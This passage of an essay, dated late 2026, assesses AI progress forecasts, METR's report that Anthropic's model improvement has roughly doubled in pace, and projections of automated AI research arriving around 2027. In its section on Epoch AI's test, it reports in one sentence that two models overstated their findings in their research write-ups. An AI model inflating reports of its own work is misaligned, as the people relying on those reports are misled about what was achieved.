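| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, who was more bullish than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
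| When AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize ones | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company in September 2026 | $38 billion (*AI 2027*) | About $65 billion |

Todd traces his misses to two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether that would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark points as equal steps. When scores are low and growing exponentially, going from 2% to 4% takes as much progress as going from 10% to 20%.

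He thinks company leaders were only a little too optimistic, because what they said would happen in six months took six to 18. By the pace measure, progress was 33% to 100% as fast as they predicted, so their record isn't clearly better than that of *AI 2027*.

Almost all of these questions concern benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Todd and most others were cautious about the wider economy. They expected no large effect on growth or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, concedes that people who predicted rapid improvement were right, but asks where the growth and job losses are. The record therefore supports faster forecasts for an Automated Coder (AC) or a SAR more than for transformative AI.

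### What METR found at Anthropic

The largest revision of the year followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

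The main published evidence is a graph of scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025 the scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They now rise about 29 points a year, so the earlier rate must have been about 15. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in the documentation for a recent public model, and METR's figure of 1.9 is higher because it includes newer internal models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

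METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the change. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that 80%, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR took no payment from Anthropic and disclosed that a member of its team had declined a job offer from the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models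 About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The published graph is also less certain than its interval suggests. Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The lower figure of 1.4 could mean that Anthropic started from an unusually slow period and was partly catching up, or that it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

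The philosopher Toby Ord reads the graph differently, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Once he allows for that jump, he finds progress only 1.4 times as fast. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump plus a 1.63-fold increase in slope fits quite well. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris defends METR, pointing out that the graph isn't the main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

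AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate progress on messier work. It could also miss progress. AI's scores on mathematics tests haven't started rising much faster, even though AI has begun solving famous open problems.

The staff surveys add little. METR considered employees' reports of a 12-fold productivity gain to be very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into answering the informal Slack polls and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions.

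### From twice as fast to 2027

To use METR's finding, a forecaster needs the part of the acceleration that AI causes. If progress is a times as fast as before and AI accounts for a share s of the increase, AI alone makes it

1 + s × (a − 1)

times as fast. With METR's central figures, that is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72, close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project took from the report.

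| Total acceleration (a) | If AI causes half of it | If AI causes 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3, near the low end for METR | 1.15 | 1.24 |
| 1.4, Ord's reading | 1.20 | 1.32 |
| 1.9, METR's estimate from AECI | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 3, near the high end for METR | 2.00 | 2.60 |

Whether the report is surprising depends on which row is used. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Greenblatt has since said he was seriously wrong, but under Ord's reading his forecast was about right.

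Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a 1.7-fold acceleration is much larger than it sounds, because AI can speed up only part of what makes models better. If training compute grows no faster than before, better methods have to supply all the extra growth in effective compute. Cotra, who wrote the report on biological anchors, now works at METR but had no part in the study.

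Suppose training compute grows 5-fold a year and methods previously improved 4-fold a year. To double the overall rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, methods would have to improve 3.2 times as fast. (Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3.) Researchers also need chips for experiments. If labour and chips matter equally, the speed-up in methods is only the square root of the speed-up in labour, so researchers would have to work about 3.2² ≈ 10 times as fast. For a 1.7-fold acceleration, they would have to work about 6 times as fast. Cotra also gets roughly 10 for a doubling, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find. The figure of 10 is close to the 12 that staff report, but it rests on a very simple model.

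Lifland and colleagues then estimated the date of a SAR in several ways.

| Method | Date for a SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend self-reported uplift exponentially | Mid-2028 |
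| Keep only the AI Futures Model's runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration now | February 2027 (median) |

Of the five methods, only the last includes any further acceleration from automation, which is partly why its date is so early. Adding a requirement that the runs show a 1.2-fold acceleration in May moved the date later, because this requirement implies slower growth since then.

All the authors now think a SAR will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will exist before 2028. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects these events soonest, gave only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

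### Evidence that AI can't yet do the research alone

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method by themselves. The researchers chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper on it to find something as good. After experiments costing thousands of dollars in computing time, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their findings in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but still fell short. They already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence of whether models can invent such a method.

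Epoch AI's result is compatible with what METR's interviewees said, which is that most of the speed-up comes from AI assisting people. A researcher can try ten of Claude's ideas and keep the one that works, even if Claude couldn't have picked it, but a SAR would have to pick it without help. The result is therefore evidence against the step from a doubled pace to a SAR within a year, though it concerns one invention and models weaker than those Anthropic uses internally.

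Other tests show similar gaps. OpenAI found that its agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs but only 35% of attempts to launch them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Two of the six have the highest scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, the same kind of index METR relied on.

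According to 80,000 Hours, Claude did almost none of Anthropic's research tasks from start to finish early this year and about a quarter by August, with people supervising. If that share keeps growing as fast, the results of tests on public models will soon be out of date.

### Good updating or overreaction

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved both later and earlier since April 2025.

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
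|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | Late 2020s or early 2030s |
| Start of 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

(The April 2025 entry for Lifland is the range for Kokotajlo's co-authors as a group.) The first and last rows are for different events from the others, so they aren't directly comparable with them. In the spring, the authors moved their forecasts to earlier dates and gave two reasons. Newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend, and AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

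Forecasts should change as new evidence arrives, so frequent revision doesn't show that a forecaster knows nothing, as critics sometimes suggest. But a well-calibrated forecaster can't predict the direction of the next revision, because anyone who expects to move to an earlier date should do so now. The last three revisions were all towards earlier dates. If each was equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, so this is only weak evidence that the forecasters react too slowly.

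Probability theory also provides a check on the size of the revisions. If a calibrated forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all later changes, including the last one to 0 or 1, add up on average to p × (1 − p). Someone who starts at 30% and swings to 70% and back three times has a total of 6 × 0.4² = 0.96, more than four times the expected 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and is almost certainly overreacting.

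At the start of 2026 Kokotajlo gave an AC a 50% chance of arriving by late 2029. In August his 90th percentile was April 2030, so the chance of an AC by late 2029 had risen to just under 90%. The square of that change is about 0.15, well below the expected total of 0.25 for squared changes in a forecast that starts at 50%. The change in probability was therefore ordinary, even though his median moved by two years.

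November is harder to judge. Before METR's report, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by then. Suppose a real speedup of that size would make METR ten times as likely to reach its conclusion. The odds then rise from 4:96 to 40:96, a probability of only 29%. To reach 50%, the speedup would have to make that conclusion 24 times as likely, and outsiders can't judge whether it would because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence.

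But the 4% was doubtful. Lifland and colleagues had always adjusted their model's output for possible mistakes, and they now think parts of the model were wrong, though they aren't sure which. Someone who started at 15% would reach 64% on the same evidence. The size of a reasonable update therefore depends mainly on how much the forecaster trusted the old model. Zvi, who had already expected such a speed-up, made only minor changes.

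Treating 1.7 as a measured fact risks overreaction. Keeping only the runs that match it selects the most extreme runs of a model that gave it almost no probability, and any error in METR's estimate directly shifts the forecast date. The agreement between the methods in the table is also weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on data from Anthropic.

A safer approach is to average the forecasts for the estimate being right and being wrong, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a reader had given a SAR a 15% chance of arriving by the end of 2027, but would give it 60% if AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold. If the reader thinks the 1.7-fold estimate is 60% likely to be right, the new probability is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.15, or 42%. These inputs are guesses, but using them is easier to defend than leaving the forecast at 15% or moving it to 60%.

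The next few months will help distinguish between the explanations. If Anthropic keeps its recent pace, its best model should gain about 14 or 15 points on AECI in six months. Ord's reading implies a gain of about 11, and the old trend about 8. Further acceleration would push the gain above 15. Outsiders can see the difference promptly only if Anthropic publishes scores for its unreleased models. McCandlish has promised a report with the company's analysis.
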